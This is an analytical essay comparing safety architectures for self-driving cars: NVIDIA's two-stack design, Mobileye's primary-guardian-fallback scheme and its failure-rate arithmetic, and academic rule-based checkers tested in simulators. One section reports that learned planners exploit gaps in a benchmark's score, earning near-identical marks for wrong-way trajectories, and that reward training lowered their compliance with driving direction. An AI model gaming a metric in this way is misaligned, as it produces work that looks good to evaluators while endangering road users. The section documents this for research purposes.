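Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, named the CLA the best performer of the 49 models it tested in 2025. Its scores cover how well a car protects people in a crash and how well features such as emergency braking and lane-keeping help to prevent one. The award is good evidence that the CLA's emergency braking, part of the active safety software that NVIDIA now counts among its guardrails, works in standard tests. NVIDIA presents the award as recognition for the dual-stack design, but the scores don't measure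 how the car chooses between two plans for getting past a lorry.

Topan and colleagues explain that engineers can look for false emergency braking by replaying recordings, since the unwanted trigger is itself the evidence. The evaluator would be harder to test. Once the classical stack takes over, the car moves differently and other drivers respond to it, so only a closed-loop test can show whether the handover helped.

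### Level 4 and the newer Alpamayo models

NVIDIA plans to use the same two-stack arrangement without a human driver. In *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, Soares announces a Mercedes S-Class robotaxi for Uber's network that will run both stacks in parallel. Its reference design has two of NVIDIA's newer Thor chips, 14 cameras, nine radars and a lidar. Quartz reported that Wu planned a small Level 4 trial in 2026, robotaxis with partners in 2027 and consumer cars with Level 3 or 4 features in 2028.

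In the CLA, the driver can steer around the lorry if the car doesn't, and can brake if both stacks are wrong, but in the robotaxi the classical stack is the only fallback on board. By November 2026, NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* described Alpamayo as paired with "independent safety checks". The page doesn't define "independent", and two stacks that use the same cameras can still fail from the same cause.

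The teacher model for the learned driver has grown from 10 billion parameters in Alpamayo 1, released in January 2026, to 34 billion in Alpamayo 2 Super, which takes input from up to seven cameras. NVIDIA says developers can distil this larger model into compact models for the Thor chip. Besides a trajectory, it can output a written explanation and a short label for the intended action, such as "yield" or "change lanes". A checker could compare the label with the trajectory and reject a plan labelled "yield" in which the car keeps accelerating.

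In closed-loop simulation on 913 reconstructed scenes, Alpamayo 2 Super scored 1.50 ± 0.13, against 1.37 ± 0.10 for a version of Alpamayo 1.5. The ranges overlap, so the gain is uncertain. In the published set-up for such tests, the model drives without the classical stack, so the scores don't show how often that stack would have intervened or whether it would have improved the driving.

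## Mobileye: a primary system, a guardian and a fallback

Mobileye, which published the RSS formula, has shipped more than 200 million driver-assistance chips and now wants to sell systems that drive without supervision. It disagrees with Tesla and Wayve about more than whether to add a checker. Amnon Shashua, its founder and chief executive, and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, its chief technology officer, want developers to split driving among subsystems that fail separately, because they doubt that one network trained on everything can go long enough between failures. They made this case in a presentation and a safety paper in 2024 and have added to it since.

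### Ten million hours

Mobileye measures safety by mean time between failures, or MTBF. *Autonomous decisions* (Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, 2024) gives 10 million hours as the target Mobileye discusses with carmakers for "eyes-off" driving. A car driven for an hour a day would take about 27,000 years to cover that. The paper compares the target with public data on Tesla's FSD, which at the time needed a critical intervention about every 300 miles, or roughly every 10 hours. That comparison is out of date because the software has changed a great deal, and most interventions don't prevent a crash, but the target is still useful.

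Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz then ask how much a single network can improve with more data. If it still fails in 1,000 rare situations, each occurring once in a billion hours, it will fail once every million hours overall, and the developer has to fix about 900 of those situations to reach the target. A million cars each driving an hour a day would encounter one such situation a day. They conclude that the job would take around three years, even if every fix worked and broke nothing else.

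In Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz's example, progress slows because each fix makes the next failure rarer. With 500 situations left, the fleet meets one every two days, and with 100 left it meets one every ten days. The waits add up to more than six years. A larger fleet would shorten this. At Elluswamy's figure of 500 years of driving a day, or about 4.4 million hours, the six years would fall to about a year and a half if the network were driving all that time. Tesla can also stage rare scenes in simulation. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz admit that nobody knows how the rare cases are really distributed, and that the real distribution could be better or worse than in their example.

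Two years later, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) wrote in *Driving The Long Tail* that scaling is necessary but not sufficient. They borrowed a rule of thumb from language models that error falls very slowly as data grows. With the exponent they used, cutting the error by a factor of 10,000 would take 10⁴⁰ times as much data. Nobody has tested the rule over anything like that range, so the number illustrates diminishing returns but is a poor forecast.

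Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, offer an explanation for the slowness. In ordinary driving several actions are usually fine, but a recording shows only the one the driver chose. Each ordinary example therefore pushes the network in a partly random direction, and there are so many of these examples that their combined effect outweighs that of the few examples of a rare situation. In their mathematical model, a situation ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much data. Their model is a small artificial network, and they write that the analysis "does not mean end-to-end learning can't work".

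Mobileye's remedy is a software agent called Meteor, which looks for patterns in the system's failures, such as missing pedestrians whose legs are hidden, then finds or generates more examples for training. An end-to-end developer could do the same, and Tesla's cars already pick out rare events. The 2026 articles therefore support choosing data carefully more than they support splitting up the driver. The argument for splitting it up is that several imperfect systems can check each other.

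### When three systems can't vote

Mobileye calls its design a compound AI system. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) explains that separate models handle sensing, planning and acting, engineers write some rules by hand, such as RSS, and different sensors provide redundant coverage. Shashua compares the design to a chatbot that passes a long multiplication to a calculator.

Redundant sensors need a rule for disagreements. Suppose a car is following a van, and its camera, radar and lidar are each used to determine whether to brake hard. If the car brakes whenever any of the three signals for it, needless braking becomes about three times as frequent, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*. A majority vote avoids this increase, and an error in one sensor can then neither trigger hard braking nor prevent it.

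Voting only works if the answers can match. At a motorway exit, the camera might place the lane along old markings that lead up the ramp, the radar might place it straight ahead, and the lidar might place it half a metre to the left of the radar's position. No two answers match, so there is no majority. Averaging them could be worse than picking one at random, because the average of "take the ramp" and "go straight on" points at the barrier between them.

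*Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a 2024 presentation by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, replaces the vote with a rule called Primary-Guardian-Fallback, or PGF. The primary system produces an answer, such as where the lane is. The guardian checks only whether that answer is valid, so it never has to produce a lane of its own. If the answer is valid, the car uses it, and if not, the car uses the fallback's.

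For a yes-or-no decision, the rule gives the same result as a majority vote. Mobileye uses the example of a camera as primary, a radar as guardian and a lidar as fallback. If the camera and radar agree on whether to brake, the car follows that decision. If they disagree, the lidar will match one of them, and the car follows the lidar.

### How three mediocre systems make a good one

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz prove by cases that PGF has the same advantage as majority voting. If each system fails with probability at most ε and the failures are independent, the combination fails with probability on the order of ε².

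| Which systems are wrong | What the car does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Primary only | The guardian rejects the primary and the car uses the fallback | Safe |
| Guardian only | The guardian rejects a good answer and the car uses the fallback | Safe |
| Fallback only | The car uses the primary | Safe |
| Primary and guardian | The guardian accepts a bad answer | Failure |
| Primary and fallback | The guardian rejects the primary and the car uses a bad fallback | Failure |
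| Guardian and fallback | The guardian rejects a good answer and the car uses a bad fallback | Failure |

The car fails only if at least two of the three systems are wrong, and there are three pairs of systems. If the failures are independent, the chance that both systems in a pair are wrong is at most ε², so the chance that the car fails is at most 3ε². When each system fails with probability ε, the exact figure is 3ε² − 2ε³, because adding the pairs counts a failure of all three systems three times instead of once.

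Suppose each system fails once in 1,000 hours, so ε is 0.001 per hour. Then 3ε² is three in a million, or one failure in about 333,000 hours, which is 30 times short of the 10-million-hour target. To reach the target, each system could fail no more than about once in 5,500 hours, while a single network could fail no more than once in 10 million hours. This difference is Mobileye's main argument for splitting up the driver. The calculation treats each failure as lasting a whole hour. If failures last only a few seconds, two independent failures in the same hour will rarely overlap, so the combined failure rate is even lower.

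The same arithmetic reduces the amount of test data needed. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes how BMW approached the safety of its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In a simplified example, three sensors vote on whether to brake for a pedestrian, and in 1,000 encounters they miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. If the misses are independent, the vote should fail in about 1.1 of every 100,000 encounters. If engineers tested only the result of the vote, they would need about 100,000 successful stops, 100 times as much data, to support the same estimate.

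Both calculations assume that the systems fail independently. If one cause can defeat two systems at once, the ε² bound no longer holds. Mobileye tries to achieve independence by using different sensors. *True Redundancy* describes one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone, and Mobileye plans to combine the two subsystems in a production car. Building a complete driver from each set of sensors is a serious attempt at separation. The BMW example also assumes independence because the sensors work differently, but Werling and colleagues call this a first analysis, and their framework includes a separate step for dependent failures.

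The table also shows why the guardian and the fallback should be different systems. If one stack did both jobs and detected a lorry that wasn't there, it could reject a good plan and replace it with a bad one, such as an emergency stop on a motorway. With one stack in both roles, the combined system would fail about as often as that stack does.

The theorem also assumes that the switch between the systems never fails. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, points out that handover logic between redundant systems adds complexity and new ways to fail, and that research on safety algorithms gives these problems too little attention. If the switch in the example failed once in 100,000 hours, it would cause more than three times as many failures as all the pairs in the table together, and the whole system would fail about once in 77,000 hours. A switch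 is much simpler than a driver, so engineers may be able to make it far more reliable than that, but they would have to demonstrate that reliability, particularly for a handover halfway through a lane change.

Mobileye describes PGF's place in the car in two ways. In the presentation's example, the three systems deal with lane position, so the guardian checks perception. On Mobileye's website, the primary and the fallback are complete driving systems that each produce a trajectory, and the guardian judges the primary's trajectory. The first arrangement wouldn't stop the car from planning a dangerous overtaking manoeuvre in a lane it had located correctly. Mobileye relies on RSS to prevent planning mistakes of that kind.

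### The sensor that never gets trained

A single end-to-end network can also take in cameras, radar and lidar and learn how to combine them, but Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz argue that a network trained jointly on all three tends to rely on whichever sensor is easiest to learn from. They call this the shortcut learning problem and illustrate it with an artificial example.

The correct answer is +1 or −1, with equal chances, and might stand for "brake" and "don't brake". The radar and the lidar each report it directly and are wrong once in 1,000 cases. The camera is just as accurate, but its answer has to be worked out by multiplying three signals, each +1 or −1, and any one or two of them are useless without the rest. This reflects how much more a network has to learn to interpret an image than to use a distance reading.

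If engineers train a separate system for each sensor and take a majority vote, the result is wrong about three times in a million. A single network trained on all the sensors at once learns to use the radar and lidar first. It then gets nearly every example right, so there is little left for training to correct. The camera can help only when the radar and lidar disagree, which happens in about one example in 500. Until the network learns to use the camera, it can only guess in those cases, and it is wrong half the time. Its error rate therefore stays at about one in 1,000, no better than the radar alone.

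The network does eventually learn to use the camera. According to the theorem, this takes about 1/ε times as long as it would with the camera alone, or about 1,000 times as long here. If training with the camera alone needed a million examples, joint training would need about a billion.

The example proves that joint training can waste a good sensor. It is much less clear whether real driving networks do this, because Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua chose signals for which partial learning is worth nothing. In real driving, a network that has learned only a little about images can already tell that a large dark shape ahead might be a vehicle. Developers also seldom train on the final answer alone. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua write that pretrained image networks reduce shortcut learning, and that extra outputs such as objects and occupied space give stronger supervision. Tesla's network and UniAD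 both have such outputs.

Wayve may avoid the problem another way, by training its model on every combination of sensors. If that includes examples with the camera alone, the network can't rely on the lidar in those examples. In the artificial example, showing the camera alone a third of the time would make the network take about three times as long to learn to use the camera as it would with camera-only training, instead of 1,000 times as long. Wayve hasn't presented its training as an answer to Mobileye, but an engineer could test whether it avoids the problem by switching off the radar and lidar inputs and comparing the network with one trained only on cameras.

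The sensor version of the argument doesn't apply to Tesla, which uses only cameras, but a related version does. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a network that learns to stop or go based on what the cars around it do, without learning the reason to stop. This resembles Elluswamy's own worry about shaking tree branches. The example is a good reason to test a network in scenes where the other drivers are wrong, but it doesn't mean the network has to be split into three.

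### Better than humans, and no unreasonable risk

aeemobility's *New safety architecture for autonomous driving* summarises the two requirements in the safety paper by Shalev-Shwartz, Moran Molnar, Ilai Granot, Almog Shany and Shashua. A self-driving system must go at least as long between failures as human drivers do, and it must not take unreasonable risks. The supplier must be open about where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risks.

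Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) explain in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* why the first requirement isn't enough. Human crash statistics include people who are drunk or texting, and society expects drivers to take care as well as to have a good average. An average can also hide a failure that happens every time a rare situation arises. Suppose a car always fails to notice a fallen motorcyclist lying in its lane, and meets one every 100 million hours. If it otherwise fails once in 10 million hours, this flaw would lower its MTBF only to about 9.1 million hours. Most people would still call it a defect, because an engineer could reproduce it on a test track at will.

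Some risks are reasonable, however. Mobileye gives the example of a residential street with parked cars on both sides, where a child on a fast electric bike might suddenly ride out. A car that could stop in time in every such case would have to drive so slowly that it would block the street. People drive faster and accept some risk so that they can get where they are going.

Mobileye assigns a method to each kind of error. According to Driving Vision News, RSS covers planning errors, functional safety covers broken hardware and software bugs, and ISO 21448 covers errors that engineers can reproduce. Shashua's example of an unreasonable failure in this last group is a baby lying on the road, while he considers two tyres going flat at once a reasonable risk. PGF covers the rest, which he calls black swans, rare failures that are hard to predict or reproduce. So Mobileye doesn't offer the three-system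 rule as a substitute for finding and fixing known weaknesses.

Neither requirement favours a particular architecture, so Tesla or Wayve could adopt both and try to meet them with one network. The second requirement is also only as strict as the company applying it chooses, since Mobileye draws the line itself. It promises to disclose where the line is, which would at least let a regulator object.

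The first requirement is much easier than Mobileye's other targets. An older Mobileye post, which survives as the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, calls for an MTBF of 50 million hours, 1,000 times the human one, which implies a human figure of about 50,000 hours. Three independent systems that each fail once in 1,000 hours would beat that nearly sevenfold. A single network would need 50,000 hours to match humans, which is hard but far less than 10 million. The case for splitting the driver into independent systems is therefore much stronger for a fleet operator who can't tolerate a crash every day than for a company that only has to beat the average driver.

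### The replies, and what Mobileye has built

Mobileye still uses end-to-end learning. In the 2024 presentation, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz say that their network has an additional output that produces control commands directly, which they consider fine "as a low MTBF redundant component". A component that fails often can still be useful if it fails independently of the others. But this output shares layers with the network's other outputs, so a mistake in those layers could affect them all. If this output served as the guardian for a plan based on the others, the ε² bound wouldn't apply.

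Elluswamy's main objection to modular systems, that information gets lost between the parts, also applies to Mobileye. Three subsystems with different sensors could all report where the geese on the road are but not whether the geese intend to move, if the description they produce doesn't include intent. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz accept that an explicit description loses information, but they think the loss is tolerable and that a subsystem which skips the description can recover part of it. The additional output is one such subsystem.

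Kendall objects that combining approaches adds cost and complexity, and Mobileye's prices support his point about cost. Driving Vision News reports $2,000 to $2,500 for the supervised system and $4,500 to $6,000 for Chauffeur, the eyes-off version, which adds radars and lidars. Mobileye considers the extra hardware necessary to remove the human fallback.

Mobileye has since added a learned layer that reasons about the whole scene. Schwiger (2026), in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, reports that Shashua presented it to investors in January 2026. Fast software, including the safety layer, makes the immediate decisions, and the slower layer deals with context. Mobileye says the slower layer's decisions don't affect safety, which is hard to accept for every case. If the slower layer missed the fire in Waymo's example of the burning vehicle, a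 safety layer that checked only distances would let the car drive past.

Mobileye doesn't have a long driverless record, which would be the strongest evidence for the whole design. Road to Autonomy's *Mobileye Sure Doesn't Lack Confidence, But Can It Deliver L4?* (2026) notes that the company has promised robotaxis for nearly a decade but has no commercial driverless service, while Waymo operates in 11 cities. In December 2025 the Oslo transport operators Ruter and Holo chose a Volkswagen van with Mobileye's system for their next self-driving service. Mobileye also plans to start its own robotaxi business in a US city in 2027, according to Pulse 2.0's *Mobileye To Establish Vertically Integrated Robotaxi Business In U.S. City In 2027*.

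In 2024, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz cited Waymo as proof that an engineered system can be safe enough, and wrote that there was no precedent for reaching that level of safety by improving a network with data alone. Waymo is weaker support than it looks, because it trains the parts of its driver jointly and its validation layer isn't known to follow the primary-guardian-fallback (PGF) rule. Tesla has since begun driverless rides in three Texas cities, but outsiders don't know its failure rate or whether a checker helps its network.

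Mobileye could test its key assumption, that the camera subsystem and the radar-lidar subsystem fail independently, by running the two side by side in supervised cars. If each fails once in 1,000 hours, 100,000 hours of driving would produce about 100 failures of each. If the failures are independent, there is only about a one in ten chance that both ever fail in the same hour. Two or three such hours would be strong evidence against independence. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz's presentation of the theorem includes no such count.

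## Filtering, correcting and rescoring a learned planner's output

The developers publish few figures on what their checkers do on the road, but academic researchers publish far more. They build checkers around openly available driving networks and compare each network's driving with and without the checker, usually in a simulator. These checkers variously choose another path, correct the command or hand over to a fallback.

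### Scoring many paths and driving the best

In rescoring, a learned planner proposes dozens of trajectories, and another program simulates each one a few seconds ahead, scores the results and sends the best trajectory to the car.

Much of this research uses the scoring formula of the NAVSIM benchmark, which *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced. For each test scene, the simulator drives a virtual car along the planned trajectory for four seconds while all other road users repeat the movements they made in a recording of real traffic. It then works out the PDM Score, or PDMS:

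> PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

*CodeWAM* (2026) defines most of the terms. NC, no at-fault collisions, is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits an object and 0 if it hits another road user. DAC, drivable-area compliance, is 1 only if the whole car stays on the drivable surface. EP, ego progress, compares how far the car gets along its route with how far a reference planner gets, on a scale from 0 to 1. TTC, time to collision, drops from 1 to 0 if at any moment the car would hit something within a set time at its current speed and direction. C is comfort.

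A plan that hits a road user or leaves the road scores zero, however much progress it makes. The other terms trade off against each other. Suppose the car comes up behind a cyclist. A plan that slows down and follows makes 60% of the reference planner's progress and gets full marks for the rest, so it scores (3 + 5 + 2) / 12, or 0.83. A plan that squeezes past with too little margin gets full marks for progress but none for TTC, and scores 7/12, or 0.58. A plan that stops gently and stays there gets no marks for progress and also scores 0.58, although the close pass is probably worse for the cyclist. The 5, 5 and 2 are the kind of hand-set weights that Elluswamy says nobody can get right in advance.

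### The rule-based planner behind the formula

PDM stands for Predictive Driver Model, a planner that Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built from hand-written rules. Its main version contains no neural network and works as follows:

1. It chooses a lane to follow and reads the lane's centreline from the map.
2. It assumes that every other road user will keep its present speed and direction.
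3. It makes 15 proposals by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the limit, with three positions: on the centreline, a metre to the left and a metre to the right. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula more than twenty years old for following the car in front, fills in the speeds.
4. It simulates each proposal for four seconds and scores it for traffic rules, progress and comfort.
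5. It drives the proposal with the highest score, or brakes hard if even that one would lead to a collision within two seconds.

Dauner and colleagues tested the planner on 1,118 scenarios from nuPlan, an earlier benchmark. With simulated traffic that reacted to the car, it scored 92 out of 100. The car-following formula alone scored 77, and the best learned planner from another group scored 72. Until then, researchers had mostly compared learned planners with each other.

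The result is weaker evidence for rule-based planning than it looks, however. The simulator gave every planner the exact positions of all road users, and the PDM planner's scoring function closely resembles nuPlan's own, so the planner chose its proposals by nearly the same measure it was tested on. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents nuPlan, adds that the reactive traffic follows a car-following formula similar to the planner's, which may favour a planner that uses one. The planner also can't go around a double-parked lorry, since every proposal stays within a metre of the same centreline. With replayed traffic it still scored 93, against 94 for a replay of the human driver, so the scenarios can't have required such manoeuvres very often.

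### Networks that predict the score

The simulator can score a path because the recording shows what everyone did next. A car on the road doesn't have that information, so recent systems train a network to predict the score. In *CLOVER* (2026), one network turns images from four cameras into a set of candidate trajectories. A second network, trained on sub-scores from the real simulator, predicts those sub-scores for each candidate based on the trajectory and the scene. The system then combines them using the official formula and picks the candidate with the highest total.

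A scorer like this can be largely separate from the planner. In *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026), the planner stays frozen while nine networks, one for each component of a newer version of the formula, are trained to score its candidates. Their ranking can differ from the planner's, but they rely on scene features that the planner computes. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) finds that a planner's own scores are a poor guide for choosing among acceptable paths. Its method averages four scorers trained on different data, then picks the smoothest of the planner's near-equal paths.

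Like any learned checker, such a scorer is hard to verify, and it can discard the right trajectory. *CoSel* (2026) uses a planner that selects from a fixed set of trajectories. The closest candidate is within 6 cm of the human driver's trajectory in half of the training frames, and less than 23 cm away in 99% of them, so the set nearly always contains a good path in ordinary driving. But a scorer that hasn't detected a child behind a van has no basis for ranking a path that slows down above the others, and *CoSel* points out that the planner can discard its response to a hazard it hasn't detected. The system therefore always adds a plan to stop back to the candidates before the final choice.

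### What happens when the score becomes the goal

A planner that picks the highest-scoring path will exploit whatever the score leaves out. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with driving direction, which has no weight in the formula above. The paper compares 42 pairs of trajectories that were nearly identical except that one of each pair ran on the wrong side of the road. The wrong-way trajectories covered an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic, yet the mean difference in score within pairs was about 0.00002.

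Trained planners show the same gap. ReCogDrive learned first by imitating human drivers and then from rewards for a high PDM Score. The reward training raised the smaller version's score from 0.863 to 0.905 but lowered its compliance with driving direction from 0.980 to 0.967. Another planner improved on both measures, so the decline isn't inevitable. Zhu and colleagues also examined a method that leaves the network unchanged and searches for higher-scoring paths while the car is driving. The paths with the highest predicted scores did slightly better on the official formula but worse on direction.

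The newer formula, given in full in *SparseDriveV2* (2026), closes this gap. Wrong-way driving and red-light violations can now reduce the score to zero, as collisions and road departures already could, and lane keeping is added to the weighted average. However, according to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), a plan loses nothing for breaking a rule if the human driver in the recording also broke it. This exception is sensible when the human had to cross the line to pass a lorry, but it also excuses a plan when the human was simply driving badly.

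Other gaps are harder to close by adding another term. The comfort test is pass or fail, and Zhu and colleagues found that only 0.14% of the plans they examined failed. The simulator also smooths each plan before scoring it, because a tracking controller turns the planned path into motion. After reward training, the peak acceleration in the smaller ReCogDrive's plans rose on average from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², while the simulated car's peak forward acceleration rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². A real car with a different controller might follow the jerky plan more closely.

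### Rules as limits on throttle and steering

A checker can also act on the final command without changing the planning. The guard in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* applies five rules, each of which limits either the steering or u, a number that runs from −1 for full braking to 1 for full throttle. Each rule sets its limit based on the scene.

| Rule | What it limits |
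|---|---|
| Obstacle on the planned path | Throttle and brake |
| Speed limit | Throttle and brake |
| Red light | Throttle and brake |
| Pedestrian in or about to enter the crossing corridor | Throttle and brake |
| Steering at speed | Steering, more tightly the faster the car goes |

The red-light rule starts from the highest speed at which the car could still stop before the line, and compares it with the car's speed v:

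> v_stop = √(2 × a × d)
>
> upper limit on u = (v_stop − v) / v_comfort, kept between −1 and 1

Here a is the braking rate, d is the distance to the stop line less a safety buffer, and v_comfort is a constant that sets how sharply the rule reacts. Suppose the car approaches at 10 m/s, with a at 4 m/s² and v_comfort at 5 m/s. When d is 20 metres, v_stop is √160, or about 12.6 m/s, and the limit on u is +0.53, so the network may still accelerate moderately. When d is 10 metres, v_stop is √80, or about 8.9 m/s, and the limit is −0.21, so the car has to brake at 21% or more.

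If the network outputs 40% throttle and a slight left turn, the guard allows the command at 20 metres. At 10 metres, it replaces the throttle with 21% brake and leaves the steering unchanged. The general method is to find the allowed command closest to the network's output. Here, each rule limits only one of the two values, so the guard can do this without an optimizer by clipping each value to its own limit.

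The 10-metre case also shows why the rule has to start earlier. Stopping from 10 m/s within 10 metres takes braking of 5 m/s², more than the 4 m/s² the rule assumes. The rule first limits the car's acceleration at 12.5 metres, where v_stop equals the car's speed, and at 12 metres the limit is still only −0.04. A car that brakes this gently stays faster than v_stop, so it depends on the buffer, and on braking harder than 4 m/s², to stop in time.

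The rule scales its limit by the perception system's confidence, so an uncertain detection of a red light produces a weaker limit than a certain one. This avoids needless stops but makes the rule weakest when the light is hardest to see. The opposite choice, treating an uncertain signal as active, might have kept Waymo's car behind the Austin school bus.

The obstacle rule applies only to objects inside a corridor around the network's planned path, so a car parked at the kerb doesn't trigger it. If the path bends around an obstacle, the corridor narrows and the guard lets the car go round. For something moving towards the car, the required distance is the square of the closing speed divided by twice the braking rate, plus an allowance for the delay before the brakes take effect. For two cars approaching each other at 10 m/s each, with braking at 4 m/s², that is 50 metres before the allowance.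 NVIDIA's Safety Force Field required 25 metres in the same situation because it assumed both drivers would brake. The larger distance is safer if the other driver isn't looking, but it also prevents more passes that other drivers would allow.

### The guard's gains and losses

The tests used a learned driver called TFv6 in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The main benchmark, Fail2Drive, has 100 pairs of short routes with rare hazards. Both routes in a pair have the same hazard on the same road, but one uses objects and layouts like those in the training data and the other changes them. Comparing the two shows how much a driver's skill depends on familiar objects and layouts. The second benchmark, Bench2Drive, consists of situations that TFv6 already handles well.

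| Routes | Measure | TFv6 alone | With the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail2Drive, unfamiliar | Success rate | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Fail2Drive, unfamiliar | Driving score | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Fail2Drive, familiar | Success rate | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Fail2Drive, familiar | Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| Bench2Drive | Success rate | 99.0% | 94.8% |
| Bench2Drive | Driving score | 94.5 | 89 |

The guard helped in situations the network handled poorly, but it also interfered where the network was already driving well. Pedestrian collisions fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, collisions with fixed parts of the scene from 15.0% to 7.7%, and collisions with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. Because the guard can only slow the car down, its interventions also cause delay. The share of routes on which the car drove too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and the share on which it ran out of time rose by five to eight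 percentage points.

The driving score on unfamiliar routes hardly changed because it penalizes both crashes and delays. The paper attributes this to the metric and argues that benchmarks should treat a cautious stop as different in kind from a collision. That is a fair criticism, but the success rate, on which the guard looks best, barely penalizes slowness. If 92% of routes included too-slow driving and 81% still counted as successes, most of the successes must have been slow. On real roads, such slow driving would bother other people.

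All the Fail2Drive figures for TFv6 alone come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, while those with the guard come from the researchers' own runs. The network's weights were the same, but computers, software versions and random traffic can all shift CARLA results, so some of the difference may not be due to the guard. Rerunning TFv6 without the guard on the same machines would have settled this with little extra work. Each figure covers 300 runs (100 routes, three times each). On unfamiliar routes, about 212 runs succeeded without the guard and 244 with it, a gap too wide to be luck alone. The loss on familiar routes is three runs in 300, which could easily be luck. If the collision figures also come from the 300 unfamiliar runs, pedestrian collisions fell from 19 runs to nine, which is encouraging but weak evidence.

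In one of the runs shown, the network treated a painted wall as open road and drove at it. The guard stopped the car because its radar channel reacts to anything solid, whether or not the cameras recognize it. In another run, the network planned a path into the oncoming lane. No permitted command could make that path work, and the guard could not plan a different one, so it held the car still until the run timed out.

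### Handing control to a simpler driver

*ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adds to a learned planner a hazard monitor, a gate and a replacement driver that can take over completely.

The monitor predicts where the car and everyone around it will be over the next three seconds, and enlarges their outlines to allow for error. It looks for three things: a collision that is getting nearer, a red light or stop sign that the car is about to ignore, and the car stalling for no good reason. The gate acts on a collision or signal warning when four of the last five checks agree, so that one bad prediction doesn't trigger a takeover and jerk the car. The replacement driver then uses the same car-following formula as the PDM planner. It treats a red light as a stationary vehicle, and searches a grid map for a way around anything that blocks the lane. The learned planner keeps planning in the meantime,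 and regains control after 20 checks in a row find no hazard in its plans.

Wang and colleagues report that Argus prevented 64.38% of violations. This is the unweighted average of six reductions, for three kinds of violation on two benchmarks, so the reduction in stalls counts as much as the reduction in collisions. On the 220 short routes of Bench2Drive, collisions fell by 51%, ignored signals by 51% and stalls by 75%. On 20 long routes, the reductions were 66%, 65% and 77%. The average includes only the hazards that the monitor looks for, so it leaves out others such as illegal U-turns, which Wang and colleagues say the monitor doesn't cover.

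The planners that Argus protected, TCP, UniAD and VAD, date from 2022 and 2023 and drive badly in these tests. On Bench2Drive, UniAD completed 14% of routes successfully alone and 40% with Argus, and the others improved by similar amounts. None of the three completed any long routes, with or without Argus. TFv6, a newer driver, succeeded on 99% of Bench2Drive routes without a checker and about 95% with one. The two checkers are different, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the pattern agrees with the arithmetic for NVIDIA's two stacks, in which a smaller share of rejections is justified as the learned driver improves.

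Argus also shows that a system can detect a hazard and still fail to avoid it. Wang and colleagues count a takeover as necessary if it comes in the three seconds before a violation. By that measure, the monitor's recall was 0.942, so a takeover preceded about 94% of violations. Its precision was 0.639, so more than a third of takeovers were unnecessary. UniAD with Argus still had 4.9 collisions per kilometre on Bench2Drive, down from 10.7 without it. Even with perfect scene information from the simulator, it had 3.9. The replacement driver evidently failed in many situations that the monitor had recognized. It was weakest at overtaking, where two of the three planners did no better with Argus than without it.

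Wang and colleagues prove that the car stays safe if its perception and motion predictions are accurate. The collisions show how often the predictions are wrong, even in a simulator. The replacement driver's settings would not work on a real road either, because they include a braking rate of 20 m/s², about twice what good tyres can achieve on dry asphalt.

The monitor is also slow, taking about 365 milliseconds per check, nearly all of it to build a map of the scene from the cameras. At that rate, four checks take about 1.5 seconds, in which a car at 10 m/s covers 15 metres. Faster perception would help, and so would acting on fewer alarms, though that causes more unnecessary takeovers. In trials on ten routes with UniAD, taking over at the first alarm caught every violation, but only 30% of the takeovers were necessary. Requiring eight alarms out of ten raised that to 60% but missed half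 the violations. The setting that Wang and colleagues chose did best on both measures, but they had tuned it on a small sample from Bench2Drive, which is also the source of the ten routes.

### A fallback in San Francisco

The guard and Argus drove only in simulators, but an older system, described in *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021), drove on real streets. Toyota's subsidiary Woven Planet trained its planner on 300 hours of human driving. The planner wasn't strictly end-to-end, because it worked from a list of detected road users and a detailed map instead of raw images. A rule-based layer checked whether the car could physically follow each trajectory, whether it obeyed red lights, stop signs and right of way, and whether it would come too close to anyone. If the trajectory failed, the layer generated simple alternatives, such as keeping speed, keeping distance or stopping.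 It discarded those that failed the same checks and drove the one most similar to the network's original trajectory.

In simulation on 80 hours of recorded driving, the layer cut collisions by 95%, from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles. Close calls fell by 40%, but passive driving, in which the car lagged well behind the human in the recording, rose by 29.5%. Harsh braking events fell by 92%, because the network by itself drove so jerkily that the fallback was also more comfortable.

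Vitelli and colleagues then drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers on board, and the fallback was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. They take this as confirmation that the learned planner drives safely most of the time and needs help in certain situations. The figure doesn't fully support that conclusion, because nobody counted how many of the interventions were necessary. The distance was also short, since at the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, 150 miles would produce fewer than one collision.

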